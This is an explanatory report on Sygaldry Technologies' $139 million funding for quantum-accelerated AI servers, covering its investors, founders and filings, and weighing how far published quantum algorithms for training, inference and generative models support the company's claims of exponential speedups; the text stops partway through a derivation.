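# Sygaldry's $139 million for quantum-accelerated AI servers: the financing, the technology and the tests it must pass

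## The financing, the company and the machine it promises

On 14 April 2026 Sygaldry Technologies, a startup in Ann Arbor, Michigan, announced that it had raised $139 million to build quantum-accelerated AI servers. This is the company's own term for data-center machines in which quantum hardware does part of an AI calculation and classical (ordinary) chips do the rest. A quantum computer holds information in physical systems, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, and uses their quantum behavior to calculate. It can solve certain mathematical problems in far fewer steps than any known classical method, but quantum computers have so far found little commercial use. Sygaldry is betting that some AI calculations are problems of this kind, and that a machine designed around them could finish sooner and use less electricity than the chips AI companies buy today.

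Sygaldry raised the $139 million in two rounds, according to its press release, reprinted in full in Venture Capital Access Online's *Sygaldry raises $139M to build quantum computers for AI* (2026). Initialized Capital led a seed round of $34 million, and Breakthrough Energy Ventures, a fund for climate and deep technology, led a Series A of $105 million in March 2026. A seed round is usually the first large sum a startup raises from outside investors, enough to hire a team and find out whether the idea deserves more money. The Series A is the next and normally larger round, in which investors buy shares on terms the lead investor negotiates.

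### The investors and the dates

The press release lists twelve other investors. They include Y Combinator, a California program that gives very young companies a small investment and a few months of coaching, and the University of Michigan, in the company's home town. Another is "IQT", which The Quantum Insider's *Sygaldry Raises $139 Million to Build Quantum Computers For AI* (2026) spells out as In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that backs technology of use to the CIA and other US security agencies. The other nine are 468 Capital, Expeditions Fund, Morpheus Ventures, Overmatch Ventures, QDNL Participations, Rock Yard Ventures, RRE Ventures, Switch Ventures and WTI.

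That list is incomplete. Earth Venture Capital, a climate technology investor in Asia, announced through Eco-Business' *Earth VC backs quantum AI to prevent data centres becoming climate liability* that it had invested in both rounds. Z Venture Capital of Japan published its own statement, Kim's (2026) *Sygaldryへの投資* ("Investment in Sygaldry"), a day after Sygaldry's. Quantum Computing Report's *Sygaldry Technologies Raises $139M to Develop Quantum-Accelerated AI Infrastructure* includes both firms, which brings the known investors to sixteen. None of these announcements gives the amount any single investor contributed.

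A regulatory filing supports the total. A US company that sells shares without registering them for public sale must file a notice, called Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Form D* (2026) sets the deadline at 15 days after the first sale. According to Innolope's *Sygaldry Technologies, Inc*, a summary of the company's filing, Sygaldry filed on the day of the announcement and reported raising $139,034,650. The figure still comes from the company, but a statement to a regulator carries more weight than a press release.

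The filing is less clear about the dates. Fifteen days before 14 April is 30 March, which fits a Series A that closed at the end of March, but the sum on the form also includes the seed money. The seed investors may at first have held contracts that converted into shares when the Series A closed, a common arrangement among young companies.

The press release omits the date of the seed round. Garfinkle (2026), in *Chad Rigetti’s Sygaldry raises $139 million to bring quantum hardware to AI*, an exclusive for Fortune, wrote that the round "closed back in August". August 2025 is much more likely than the August 2024 date given in some funding databases, because a journalist who writes "back in August" in April normally means the most recent August, and the company's early history also fits 2025 better.

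The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Information* (2024), from October 2024, lists Chad Rigetti as the only officer, serving as chief executive, chief financial officer and secretary. It gives the type of business as an online library of software components, which has no obvious connection with quantum servers and may be a clerical error. Such a filing would be odd for a company that had closed a $34 million round two months earlier. Sygaldry then joined Y Combinator's Spring 2025 group, and most companies enter that program before they raise a seed round. When Sygaldry launched publicly in May 2025, The Quantum Insider's *New Startup Sygaldry Aims to Rethink AI Infrastructure With Quantum Hardware* (2025) noted that the company had yet to disclose any funding. Startups sometimes keep a round secret, so a 2024 closing is not impossible. But if August 2025 is right, the two rounds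 closed about seven months apart, and Sygaldry had raised all of its $139 million within a year of its launch.

### The founders and the team

Garfinkle dates the founding to 2024 and names three cofounders. Rigetti, the chief executive, is a physicist who earlier founded the quantum computer maker Rigetti Computing and took it public. Idalia Friedson worked with him there as chief of staff. She was also chief strategy officer at Strangeworks, another quantum computing company, and before that set up a quantum policy center at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Michael Keiser is the AI scientist of the three. Kim describes his job as connecting the quantum hardware to AI workloads people actually run, rather than to theoretical benchmarks.

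The first public account of the company, published by The Quantum Insider in May 2025, named only Rigetti and Friedson as founders. It is unclear whether Keiser joined later or stayed out of the publicity.

The team is small. Built In's *Sygaldry*, a company profile on a jobs site, listed 30 employees in mid-2026, and Simplify's *Sygaldry Technologies*, a similar profile, gives a range of 11 to 50. The company has offices in Ann Arbor and San Francisco.

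Sygaldry's recent job advertisements give some idea of how far its work has got. In November 2026 it was looking for a manager to build and lead a team of theorists. Quantum Careers' *Senior Manager, Device and AMO Theory* (AMO stands for atomic, molecular and optical physics) lists duties that include setting the research agenda for device theory, working out how accurate each quantum operation has to be, and turning goals for the whole system into specifications for individual devices. These tasks come well before manufacture, though Sygaldry may have already settled its first design and be recruiting for the next one, since the advertisement mentions "next-generation processor design". An advertisement from 2 December, Quantum Careers' *Quantum Hardware Summer 2027 Internship Program*, offers students original research toward "multimodality quantum computers", which have several kinds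 of qubit, and the possible projects begin with setting up and testing experimental hardware.

TNW's *Quantum computing pioneer Chad Rigetti is back* suggests that Sygaldry is further along than other reports indicate, mentioning a "pilot line facility" that would lead toward commercial work with data-center operators. A pilot line is a small factory line for trial production. Sygaldry's press release doesn't mention one, and TNW gives no location, date or source, so its report is weak evidence that the facility exists.

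### AI workloads and qubits

Most AI servers today are built around graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that carry out thousands of simple arithmetic operations at the same time. This suits AI because a modern AI model is essentially a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and using the model means repeatedly multiplying big tables of those numbers together.

The work has two phases, training and inference. Training fits the model to data. The computer runs the model on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Inference is running the fitted model to get an answer. When a chatbot replies, the model produces the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model. Many image generators start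 from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains, so a single image also takes many passes. In its launch coverage, The Quantum Insider listed both token generation and this kind of image generation among the tasks Sygaldry hopes to speed up, along with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a new purpose.

Kim says the largest AI training runs draw around 100 megawatts. Sygaldry cites an estimate that meeting the demand for AI will require $5.2 trillion of investment and about 125 gigawatts of new generating capacity worldwide by 2030. Because AI needs so much power, the company and its backers talk about performance per watt, the amount of computing a given supply of power can support, at least as much as speed.

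The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of the two, described by two numbers called amplitudes, *a* for 0 and *b* for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |*a*|² and 1 with probability |*b*|², and the two probabilities add up to 1. A group of *n* qubits has one amplitude for every possible string of *n* zeros and ones, or 2ⁿ amplitudes, so 30 qubits have more than a billion.

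Measuring 30 qubits yields one string of 30 bits and destroys the rest of the information, so a quantum computer cannot try a billion answers at once and pick the best. Quantum algorithms instead exploit the fact that amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative or complex and so can cancel each other. The designer arranges the steps so that the amplitudes of wrong answers mostly cancel and those of right answers build up, which makes a measurement likely to give a right answer. Researchers know how to do this for some problems but not others, so the number of qubits alone is a poor guide to whether a quantum computer will be useful for a given task.

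Qubits are also fragile. Stray heat, radiation or a slightly inaccurate control signal can change their state. If one operation in a thousand goes wrong, a calculation of a million operations will have about a thousand errors, and its result will be useless. Engineers can reduce these errors by spreading the information of one qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly checking them in a way that reveals the errors but not the information. Together, the physical qubits form a logical qubit, which is much more reliable. A computer is fault-tolerant if it can run long calculations correctly despite errors in its parts, including errors in the checks themselves. Fault tolerance requires many more physical qubits and makes calculations slower, because every operation has to wait for its checks.

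### What Sygaldry says it will deliver

In the press release, Sygaldry says its servers "aim to exponentially speed up critical AI algorithms". It also promises that they will combine several types of qubit in a single fault-tolerant machine, work next to the classical equipment in a data center, and reduce the cost and power needed to train and run large models. Rigetti told Garfinkle in an interview that he wants Sygaldry to have its servers in commercial production and be giving customers a "speed up" on AI work around the end of the decade.

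"Exponentially" is the strongest of these words, and its technical meaning is much narrower than "a lot". If a classical method needs a million steps for some task, a quadratic speedup, which many known quantum algorithms offer, cuts the number to about its square root, 1,000. An exponential speedup cuts it to about its logarithm, which is 20 because 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is roughly a million. The gap widens as the task grows. Each time the classical count doubles, the quadratic method needs about 40 percent more steps, while the exponential method needs one more.

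Whether Sygaldry achieves a quadratic or an exponential speedup matters a great deal, because each step takes far longer on a fault-tolerant quantum computer than on a GPU. If a quantum step took a thousand times as long as a classical one, the quadratic method in this example would only match the classical method's speed, while the exponential method would still be 50 times faster than the classical one.

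Sygaldry is inconsistent about what its servers will make exponentially faster. In the body of the press release, the "aim" is to speed up "critical AI algorithms". The company description at the end of the same release is broader, with servers built "to exponentially speed up training and inference". The job advertisements of November and December 2026 repeat the broader version. If a critical algorithm takes up half the running time of a training job, even an infinitely fast quantum version would only make the whole job twice as fast. An exponential speedup of all of training would require the quantum hardware to take over nearly all of the work, which is hard to reconcile with a machine that leaves the rest to classical chips.

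The word is missing elsewhere. In the company description that Eco-Business printed with Earth Venture Capital's announcement, which is otherwise almost identical to the one in the press release, the servers only "speed up training and inference". Rigetti's goal for the end of the decade also leaves the kind of speedup unspecified. Sygaldry could meet that goal with a modest gain on one narrow task and still be far from its headline claim. The press release gives no figures for the speedup, the energy saving or the price of a server that would help distinguish these outcomes.

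The most distinctive part of the hardware plan is that it combines different types of qubit. On its home page, *Quantum-Accelerated AI*, Sygaldry compares this to a classical computer, which uses separate technologies for memory, storage, processing and the connections between them. Kim goes further than the company's own statements, saying that superconducting circuits or neutral atoms would handle calculation and memory, while particles of light would carry information between them.

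Like Sygaldry, Quantinuum, a larger quantum computing company, is pairing its quantum processors with GPUs and other classical chips in data centers, as Stevens (2026) reported this November in *Quantum error correction ushers quantum into the data center*. Sygaldry differs in its intended customer. The Quantum Insider contrasted it with the many quantum firms that build general-purpose machines and look to chemistry or cryptography for their first uses.

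Sygaldry aims for more than cheaper computing. In two advertisements it presents its servers as a way of "accelerating the path to super intelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Neither advertisement explains how a faster algorithm would lead there, so this is better read as a statement of purpose than as a specification the servers could be tested against.

Keiser describes two parallel strands of technical work. One is to "accelerate the classical algorithms AI teams already rely on". The other is to invent "entirely new quantum-native approaches to AI that classical systems simply cannot match", meaning models designed from the start to run on quantum hardware. According to Quantum Computing Report, the technology will initially accelerate existing methods. That order is plausible, though Keiser didn't specify one.

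These two strands require different evidence. To test the acceleration of an existing algorithm, one can run the same task on GPUs and on the quantum-accelerated server, check that the answers are equally good, and compare the time, energy and cost. A quantum-native model has no classical version to compare it with. Its developers would have to show that it does something useful and that no classical model does it as well, which is difficult when classical AI improves every few months. Accelerating existing algorithms is the easier claim to test for now, but the press release does not name any algorithm that the servers would run exponentially faster. The 2025 launch coverage was only slightly more specific, mentioning certain types of linear algebra and optimization problems that are common in AI.

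## Finding an AI calculation that a quantum computer can speed up

Researchers have found convincing exponential speedups for only a few kinds of problem. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) lists code-breaking and the simulation of quantum systems as the main ones. Neither is the main work of an AI data center. The best-studied route from quantum computing to AI is linear algebra, the arithmetic of vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (tables of numbers), which makes up most of a GPU's work in AI. A quantum computer does this arithmetic naturally, because each operation on *n* qubits multiplies a vector of 2ⁿ amplitudes by a matrix without handling the amplitudes one by one.

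### Solving equations with a few qubits

Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008), in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, turned this into a way of solving linear equations, now called HHL after their initials. Given a matrix A and a vector b, the task is to find the vector x for which A times x equals b. Here is a system small enough to follow by hand:

0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ = 1

0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ = 0

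The solution is x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = −0.5. HHL finds it by way of eigenvectors, the directions in which a matrix only stretches or shrinks a vector. The stretching factor is called the eigenvalue. This matrix has eigenvalue 1 in the direction (1, 1) and eigenvalue 0.5 in the direction (1, −1). To solve the system, one splits b into a part along each direction and divides each part by its eigenvalue. The quantum version, which the survey *Quantum Linear System Solvers* (2024) also lays out as a recipe, goes like this:

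1. Write b into the amplitudes of the qubits. A vector of N numbers needs log₂ N qubits, so one qubit is enough here.
2. Split the state along the eigenvectors and record each eigenvalue in some extra qubits. A procedure called phase estimation does this by letting A drive the qubits for various lengths of time. Each part of the state turns at a speed that depends on its eigenvalue. In the example, b splits equally between the two directions.
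3. Rotate one more qubit, the flag, so that its amplitude for 1 is inversely proportional to the recorded eigenvalue. In the example that amplitude is 0.5 for eigenvalue 1, and 1 for eigenvalue 0.5.
4. Undo the phase estimation and measure the flag. A result of 1 means that the division has worked, which happens 62.5 percent of the time in the example. After a 0, start again.
5. Measure the remaining qubits, whose amplitudes are now proportional to x.

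In the example, the final amplitudes are about 0.95 and −0.32, which are 1.5 and −0.5 rescaled so that their squares add up to 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with 90 percent probability and 1 with 10 percent. Each run yields only one bit, so estimating the relative sizes of the two numbers takes many runs. Finding the minus sign requires a different kind of measurement.

Nobody would solve two equations this way. But a system with a billion unknowns needs only about 30 qubits to hold x, and HHL's running time grows as

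log(N) · s² · κ² / ε.

Here *s* is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of the matrix, and *ε* is the error allowed in the answer. The condition number *κ* is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. When κ is large, a tiny change in b can change the solution a great deal, and the flag in step 4 seldom gives a 1. Harrow and colleagues compare their method with conjugate gradient, a standard classical method whose running time grows as

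N · s · √κ · log(1/ε).

HHL, the quantum method, scales exponentially better than conjugate gradient, the classical method, with the number of equations, N. It scales worse with the number of non-zero entries per row, the condition number and the precision required. For about a billion equations with ten non-zero entries in each row, a condition number of 100 and an allowed error of 1 percent, HHL needs about 3 billion steps and conjugate gradient about 500 billion, leaving out constant factors. If the condition number is 10,000 instead, HHL needs 30 trillion steps, six times as many as conjugate gradient.

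Newer quantum solvers replace the factor κ²/ε with κ·log(1/ε), according to the review in *Towards efficient quantum algorithms for diffusion probability models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). In the second example, that factor falls from 10 billion to about 46,000, which puts the quantum computer far ahead again. But the improvement applies only to preparing the state that holds x. Estimating a number from that state to within ε still takes more runs as ε shrinks.

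A better classical algorithm is very unlikely to match HHL's speed for all matrices. Harrow and colleagues showed how to turn any quantum calculation into a sparse linear system, meaning one whose matrix is mostly zeros. A fast classical solver for every such system would therefore let ordinary computers simulate quantum computers efficiently, which few researchers believe is possible. This is good evidence that HHL's speedup is real, but much weaker evidence of a speedup in any particular application, because the equations there may be easier than the worst case.

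### Getting the data in and the answer out

Anyone judging an AI claim built on these methods can check four conditions. The quantum computer must load the data quickly, the matrix must have a small condition number, the answer must be short enough to read out, and there must be no classical method that does as well. Harrow and colleagues stated the first three in the original paper.

Loading is the hardest for AI. Suppose b is a list of a billion measurements. Writing them into the qubits one at a time takes about a billion operations, which removes the exponential advantage in N before the calculation starts. Measurement also destroys the state, so the data must be loaded again for every run. A thousand runs would take a trillion loading operations, twice as many operations as the whole classical calculation in the first example above.

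Some problems avoid this because a short formula generates the data. The equations for heat flow through a uniform block of metal, for instance, have a simple repeating pattern that a quantum computer can produce during the calculation. The weights of a trained AI model (its adjustable numbers) have no such formula.

The usual proposal for data without a formula is quantum random access memory, or QRAM. Ordinary memory returns the number stored at one address. QRAM would take a combination of many addresses and return the matching combination of stored numbers. *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Statisticians and Data Scientists* (2021) gives the time for one query to a memory of N numbers as about log N, or some 30 steps for a billion numbers. But the method needs about N auxiliary qubits, so a QRAM for a small language model with seven billion weights would need billions.

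QRAM thus saves time but requires more hardware. As Jaques and Rattew (2023) point out in *QRAM*, ordinary memory also needs gates (basic switching elements) in proportion to its size, but its manufacturer generally pays for them once. Quantum gates are usually operations that control equipment must carry out again at every query. The original QRAM proposal tried to avoid this by sending signals through passive parts that would need no outside control. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* that the best known fault-tolerant designs still require qubits and time in proportion to the amount of data.

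A machine with N parts working in parallel is very large, and a fair comparison would be with a classical computer of similar size, which could also divide the work among its parts. Zhao and colleagues go further, arguing that the classical processors needed to keep a QRAM running could often solve the problem themselves. Whether a large QRAM will ever be practical is an open question, according to the survey *Quantum algorithms* (2023). A company that relies on one is taking on a second hardware project as hard as building the quantum processor.

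The effect of reading out the answer is easier to judge. Recovering all N components of x takes at least N runs, so the speedup remains only if the user needs a short output, such as an average or a random sample. Inference often meets this condition, since a classifier returns one label and a language model returns one token at a time. Training does not, because it must produce the full list of weights.

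### How classical algorithms caught up

Some of the best-known claims have failed the requirement that no classical method do as well. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that appeared exponentially faster than any classical one. In 2018 Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm with comparable performance. Finding a classical algorithm that removes a supposed exponential quantum speedup is now called dequantization.

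The recommendation problem starts from a huge table of how much each customer likes each product, with customers as rows and products as columns. Both algorithms assume that the table has low rank, which means that a few underlying tastes explain most of it. The quantum algorithm loads one customer's row from a QRAM-like data structure, keeps only the part that the main tastes explain, and measures the result to get a product the customer will probably like. Its running time grows with the logarithm of the table's size.

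Tang noticed that the data structure also helps a classical computer. If a quantum computer can use it to load a row into qubits quickly, a classical program can use it to quickly pick an entry from that row at random, with probability proportional to the square of the entry's value. Measuring the loaded qubits would pick an entry with the same probabilities.

This kind of sampling can estimate the inner product of two vectors x and y, each scaled to length 1. The inner product is the sum of all the products xᵢyᵢ, a common measure of similarity. The program picks a position *i* with probability xᵢ², computes yᵢ/xᵢ, and averages the results over many picks. With x = (0.6, 0.8) and y = (0.8, 0.6), it picks the first position 36 percent of the time and gets 1.33, and picks the second 64 percent of the time and gets 0.75. The average approaches 0.96, the correct inner product. The number of picks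 needed for a given accuracy does not depend on how many entries the vectors have. Huang and colleagues use this problem as a puzzle to show how a quantum method can look unbeatable until someone thinks of sampling.

Tang's algorithm applies the same idea to whole tables. It samples a modest number of rows and columns, works out the main tastes from the small table they form, and draws a recommendation. Researchers soon extended the approach to other quantum machine-learning algorithms. When the data has low rank and the loading method would also allow classical sampling, the quantum algorithms may still be faster, but only by a polynomial factor, such as a square or a cube, which slow quantum hardware can easily cancel out.

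HHL keeps its advantage on sparse matrices of high rank, because a program can learn little about the other rows by sampling a few. Quantum computers also keep their advantage on problems that come from quantum physics. Huang and colleagues conclude that HHL's advantage is real but that many of its proposed practical uses offer only modest speedups.

One objection to dequantization is that it gives the classical computer too much help. *Revisiting dequantization and quantum advantage in learning tasks* (2021) proves that, for some learning tasks, a classical algorithm with this sampling access is exponentially faster than a quantum algorithm that receives the data only as quantum states. So when the two perform equally well, the classical algorithm's access to the data may be part of the reason. The objection is strong when the data come from a quantum experiment, where nobody has a list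 of the amplitudes. It is much weaker for images and text, which an AI company already stores as ordinary numbers and can prepare for sampling. *Quantum Deep Learning*, a 2026 review by Ji, Chen and colleagues, also stresses that apparent quantum advantages can vanish once the classical algorithm gets comparable access to the data.

Dequantization is also still advancing. Earlier techniques did not apply to a quantum method for choosing optimized random features, which are simple random functions that a program adds together to approximate a complicated one. The obstacle was that the method inverts a matrix that a classical program cannot sample from directly. *A Quantum-Inspired Dequantization Method for Diagonally Weighted Matrix Functions* (September 2026) presents a classical algorithm that overcomes this obstacle. A speedup that existing techniques cannot dequantize could therefore still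 be dequantized later, unless a proof rules out all classical methods.

### Training, inference and image generation

Several groups have designed quantum algorithms for the calculations Sygaldry wants to accelerate. All the algorithms assume a fault-tolerant quantum computer, and none of the groups ran theirs on quantum hardware.

The most ambitious proposal is to use a quantum computer for training. *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies an HHL-type solver to gradient descent, the standard training procedure. The solver needs linear equations, and gradient descent is not linear, so the paper uses Carleman linearization, which treats the powers of a variable as new variables. For example, the rule "replace x by x − 0.1x²" is not linear in x, but it is linear in x and x² together. The square then needs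 its own rule, which involves x³ and x⁴, and so on without end, so the method drops all powers above some limit. It then combines all the training steps into one very large linear system and solves that.

Liu and colleagues prove that for a model with N weights and T training steps, the quantum running time grows as T, or in a less favorable case T², multiplied by a polynomial in log N and 1/ε. Classical training takes time proportional to N at each step, so this would be an exponential speedup in the size of the model. The proof requires small training steps and a sparse model, in which most weights are zero. The training must also be dissipative, meaning roughly that small deviations shrink rather than grow. Otherwise the error from cutting off the list becomes too large.

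To see whether real models behave like this, the researchers took an image classifier with 7 million weights, kept only the largest 10 percent of them, and trained it on ordinary computers. Their measure of the error fell at first and then grew exponentially. They therefore propose reading the weights out of the quantum computer every 100 steps and loading them again, which resets the error but temporarily lowers the model's accuracy. For a model with 103 million weights, they checked only the conditions right after removing 90 percent of the weights, and these looked similar.

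The experiments support the assumption about dissipation early in training, but they also show how hard it is to satisfy the readout condition. Keeping a tenth of 7 million weights leaves 700,000, and that number grows in proportion to the model. An exponential speedup would require the number of remaining weights to stay almost constant as models grow. Wang and colleagues, who use a similar readout scheme, estimate the work it requires at about r³/ε² for r non-zero numbers, apart from logarithmic factors. With r = 700,000, r³ alone is more than 10¹⁷. That is an upper limit, and a better scheme may exist, but the machine would have to repeat the readout every 100 steps.

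Liu and colleagues argue that their method is unlikely to be dequantized, because a classical algorithm able to solve every dissipative problem of this type could also simulate a quantum computer. The same general argument applies to HHL and has the same limitation, since training a particular image classifier may be far from the hardest case. They accept that a different classical training method might still do better.

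Inference looks more promising because its answers are short. *Quantum linear algebra is all you need for Transformer architectures* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes quantum versions of the parts of a transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. A transformer represents each token as a vector of *d* numbers and passes the vectors through many layers. In each layer, a step called attention compares every token with the others to determine which ones matter for its meaning. The quantum algorithm assumes an already trained model and circuits that make its weights available to the quantum computer, which amounts to assuming that the loading problem is solved.

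Even then, the speedup is not exponential under the conditions Guo and colleagues consider realistic. For a single layer and a text of L tokens, the algorithm uses the loading circuits about d^1.5·√L times, compared with about L·d + d² classical steps. With d = 4,096 and a text of 4,096 tokens, that means 17 million uses against 34 million steps. With a million tokens, it means about 260 million against 4 billion, a factor of 16. But each use of a loading circuit is itself a quantum calculation, probably much slower than one classical multiplication. Guo and colleagues say they do not prove an advantage for the whole task. In their numerical work, they only measured the sizes of matrices in open language models such as Llama 2 and Mistral, to check whether their assumptions were reasonable.

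Larger speedups could be possible if the matrices have a small Frobenius norm, a measure of total size equal to the square root of the sum of the squared entries. But sampling methods like Tang's also work well on such matrices, so any claimed speedup would need a careful check against them.

The number of layers is a further obstacle. If the quantum computer passes its state directly from one layer to the next, the computation required by the simplest version grows exponentially with the number of layers, and modern language models have dozens. If it instead measures the state after each layer and loads the result again, the readout and loading add to the work at every layer. A classical chatbot also saves intermediate results from earlier tokens and reuses them for the next one. A quantum transformer cannot keep such results without measuring them, because an unknown quantum state cannot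 be copied.

Rattew, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers*, tackle depth directly. They designed what they describe as the first quantum implementation of a multilayer network with nonlinear steps that needs no measurement between layers. It follows a ResNet, a common type of image classifier in which each block's input also skips ahead and joins its output. The skip connections keep the quantum amplitudes from fading away as the state moves through the network. Rattew, who co-wrote the critique of QRAM, is careful here to separate what depends on it:

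| What QRAM supplies | Proven result |
|---|---|
| Inputs and weights | Time grows as a power of log(N/ε), raised again to the number of nonlinear layers |
| Weights only | Quartic speedup for shallow networks (about the fourth root of the classical number of steps) |
| Nothing | Quadratic speedup for shallow networks |

Only the first row contains an exponential speedup in N, the size of the input, and it holds for a fixed number of layers. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and the base-2 logarithm of 3,072 is about 11.6. If each layer multiplies the number of quantum steps by only 11.6, which is a generous assumption, a network with eight nonlinear layers takes about 320 million steps. A classical computer that multiplied by a full 3,072-by-3,072 matrix in every layer would need about 75 million. The quantum method does better on larger images, but it still works best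 on shallow networks with very large inputs, and AI has mostly moved toward deep networks.

Rattew and colleagues argue that existing techniques cannot dequantize the first case. Their argument is reasonable because their method can handle dense, full-rank matrices, while Tang's approach relies on low rank. But it covers only known techniques, and the result on random features shows how quickly those can change. The quadratic speedup in the last row is the most solid of the three because it needs no QRAM, though it is far smaller than Sygaldry's word "exponentially" implies.

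The third kind of proposal concerns diffusion models, the image generators that start from random noise. Sygaldry's published method also starts from trained models in this broad family. A diffusion model can remove the noise by following a differential equation, a rule that gives the direction of change at each moment. Wang and colleagues linearized two popular classical procedures for solving this equation quickly, in the same way that Liu and colleagues did for training. A quantum linear solver then handles all the steps together.

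In their theorems, the computation required is proportional to the condition number κ and to powers of the logarithm of N/ε, where N is the point at which they cut off the linearized system. The matrix has to be sparse and available through an efficient circuit. They don't count the computation needed to prepare the starting state. They used ordinary computers to test one of the theory's conditions, that the process is dissipative, on a diffusion model trained on 100 categories of photographs. The condition held at three image resolutions.

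That is useful evidence, but the assumption that the network inside the diffusion model can be written as a short polynomial is harder to satisfy. Even the smallest model in the test worked with 1,024 numbers per image. A general third-degree polynomial in 1,024 variables has about 180 million terms for each number it has to predict, and the method only helps if nearly all of them are zero. The readout bound also assumes that most of the numbers in the result are zero, which is unusual for a picture, even in compressed form. According to the paper, the result "may not yet be a full end-to-end application".

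### An exponential saving in memory

The strongest recent claim of a quantum advantage on ordinary data doesn't rely on QRAM. In April 2026 Zhao and colleagues from Caltech, Google, MIT and the startup Oratomic proved that a small quantum computer can perform certain machine-learning tasks for which a classical computer needs exponentially more memory. Three members of the group also co-wrote the warning against illusory advantages by Huang and colleagues, and the group designed its proof to avoid the usual weaknesses.

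Their method, quantum oracle sketching, reads the data as a stream. For each item, the quantum computer makes a tiny rotation that depends on the item, then discards the item. After enough items, the rotations add up to almost the same operation as a QRAM query. For N possible items, one query with error ε needs about N/ε samples. An algorithm that makes Q queries needs about NQ²/ε, because each query has to be more accurate when there are more of them. With a million items, ten queries and an error of 1 percent, it needs roughly 10 billion samples. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a plain-language account of the work, describes this quadratic growth in Q as fundamental to building quantum queries from ordinary data.

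The tasks include solving linear systems, sorting items into two classes, and finding the main direction of variation in a data set. For each task, the number of qubits needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem size. A classical computer whose memory grows even slightly more slowly than the problem size cannot do the task with the same number of samples. The proof doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about what classical computers can do. A fixed-size summary is enough to classify any number of new items, so readout takes little work.

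The group also simulated the method on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Fewer than 60 logical qubits matched the accuracy of classical methods that used 10,000 to a million times as many units of memory. But the comparison counts one logical qubit and one stored number as equal units, so the classical methods needed at most 60 million numbers, or about 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which any phone can hold. The saving would matter for far larger problems, or for an instrument such as a particle collider that produces data faster than anyone can store it.

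Zhao and colleagues' proof that classical computers need so much memory uses data that arrive in specially structured blocks, a limitation that Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026) pointed out in November in *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams*. The useful information is spread across the blocks, so a classical computer must carry what it learned from one block to the next, and a small memory cannot hold enough. Real data may not have this structure. An earlier exponential quantum advantage, for a problem about dividing networks, disappeared when researchers put the data in random order.

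Zhao and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that their quantum algorithm works on any data that meet its general conditions, and that a classical algorithm with the same guarantee would also have to handle the hard cases. That is correct, but a company sorting film reviews only needs a program that works on film reviews. The classical methods in the simulations were general-purpose, and Zhao and colleagues left comparisons with specialized methods for later.

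Bouland and colleagues later proved for two problems, from coding theory and algebra, that an exponential memory advantage can persist when data arrives in random order. In one problem, the computer has to find a codeword (a valid message in an error-correcting code) in which every symbol passes a random test. The result strengthens the case that quantum memory has an advantage on ordinary data, but neither problem is a machine-learning task.

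The more serious limitation for Sygaldry is that these results concern memory, while the company promises speed. The quantum computer must still take in about N samples one at a time. Zhao and colleagues prove an advantage in time over classical machines with too little memory when the data keep changing. But they acknowledge that a classical computer with room for the whole data set needs a comparable number of steps and may finish sooner because each of its operations is faster. AI companies already keep their training data in storage and buy servers with terabytes of memory.

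## Sygaldry's published method for sampling from generative models

In August 2026 six Sygaldry employees, including the cofounders Rigetti and Keiser, published a paper about one algorithm the company is working on. *Scalable quantum simulation of continuous-time generative models via tensor networks* (Kodama, Wray and colleagues, 2026) studies a quantum method for extracting statistics from diffusion models and the closely related flow models. It appears to be Sygaldry's only research paper so far, which makes it the main public evidence for the company's technical claims. Some of the authors own part of the company, but their code and data are public, so outsiders can check the results.

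Layden, Sweke and colleagues (2025), researchers at IBM and several universities, developed the quantum method mathematically in *Wavefunction Flows* but did not run it. The Sygaldry group ran the first numerical test.

### From a flow model to a quantum state

A flow model treats each sample, such as an image or a protein structure, as a point with one coordinate for every number in it. It starts from a random point, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and moves the point with a velocity that depends on position and time:

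dx/dt = v(x, t).

If the velocity is right, points drawn from a bell curve end up distributed like the training data. A neural network can learn the velocity from pairs of points, each made up of a random starting point x₀ and a real example x₁. For each pair, one picks a time t between 0 and 1 and trains the network to output x₁ − x₀ at the position (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁. The lines connecting many pairs pass close to any given position, and the network learns their average direction. A diffusion model can be rewritten in the same form.

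An ordinary computer can sample efficiently from a trained flow model by following the velocity. Answering questions about the whole distribution takes more computation. To estimate the probability that a molecule takes an unusual shape, for example, a chemist would have to generate many shapes and count the unusual ones. The random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so each extra digit of precision requires a hundred times as many. Kodama and colleagues want to reduce this computation.

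The quantum method needs a qsample, a quantum state whose measurement outcomes follow a chosen probability distribution. For two outcomes with probabilities 0.64 and 0.36, the qsample is a single qubit with amplitudes 0.8 and 0.6. For a distribution p over many grid points, the amplitude at each point is √p. Measuring a qsample gives only one ordinary sample, so any gain must come from processing the state before the measurement.

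Preparing qsamples is hard in general. An efficient method for every distribution that classical computers can sample from would have consequences that complexity theorists consider unlikely. Layden and colleagues found a method that works for the distributions of trained flow models, as long as these are reasonably smooth. Their derivation starts from the continuity equation,

∂p/∂t = −∇·(v p),

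which expresses the fact that probability moves around but never appears or disappears. Writing p as Ψ² and working out the derivatives gives

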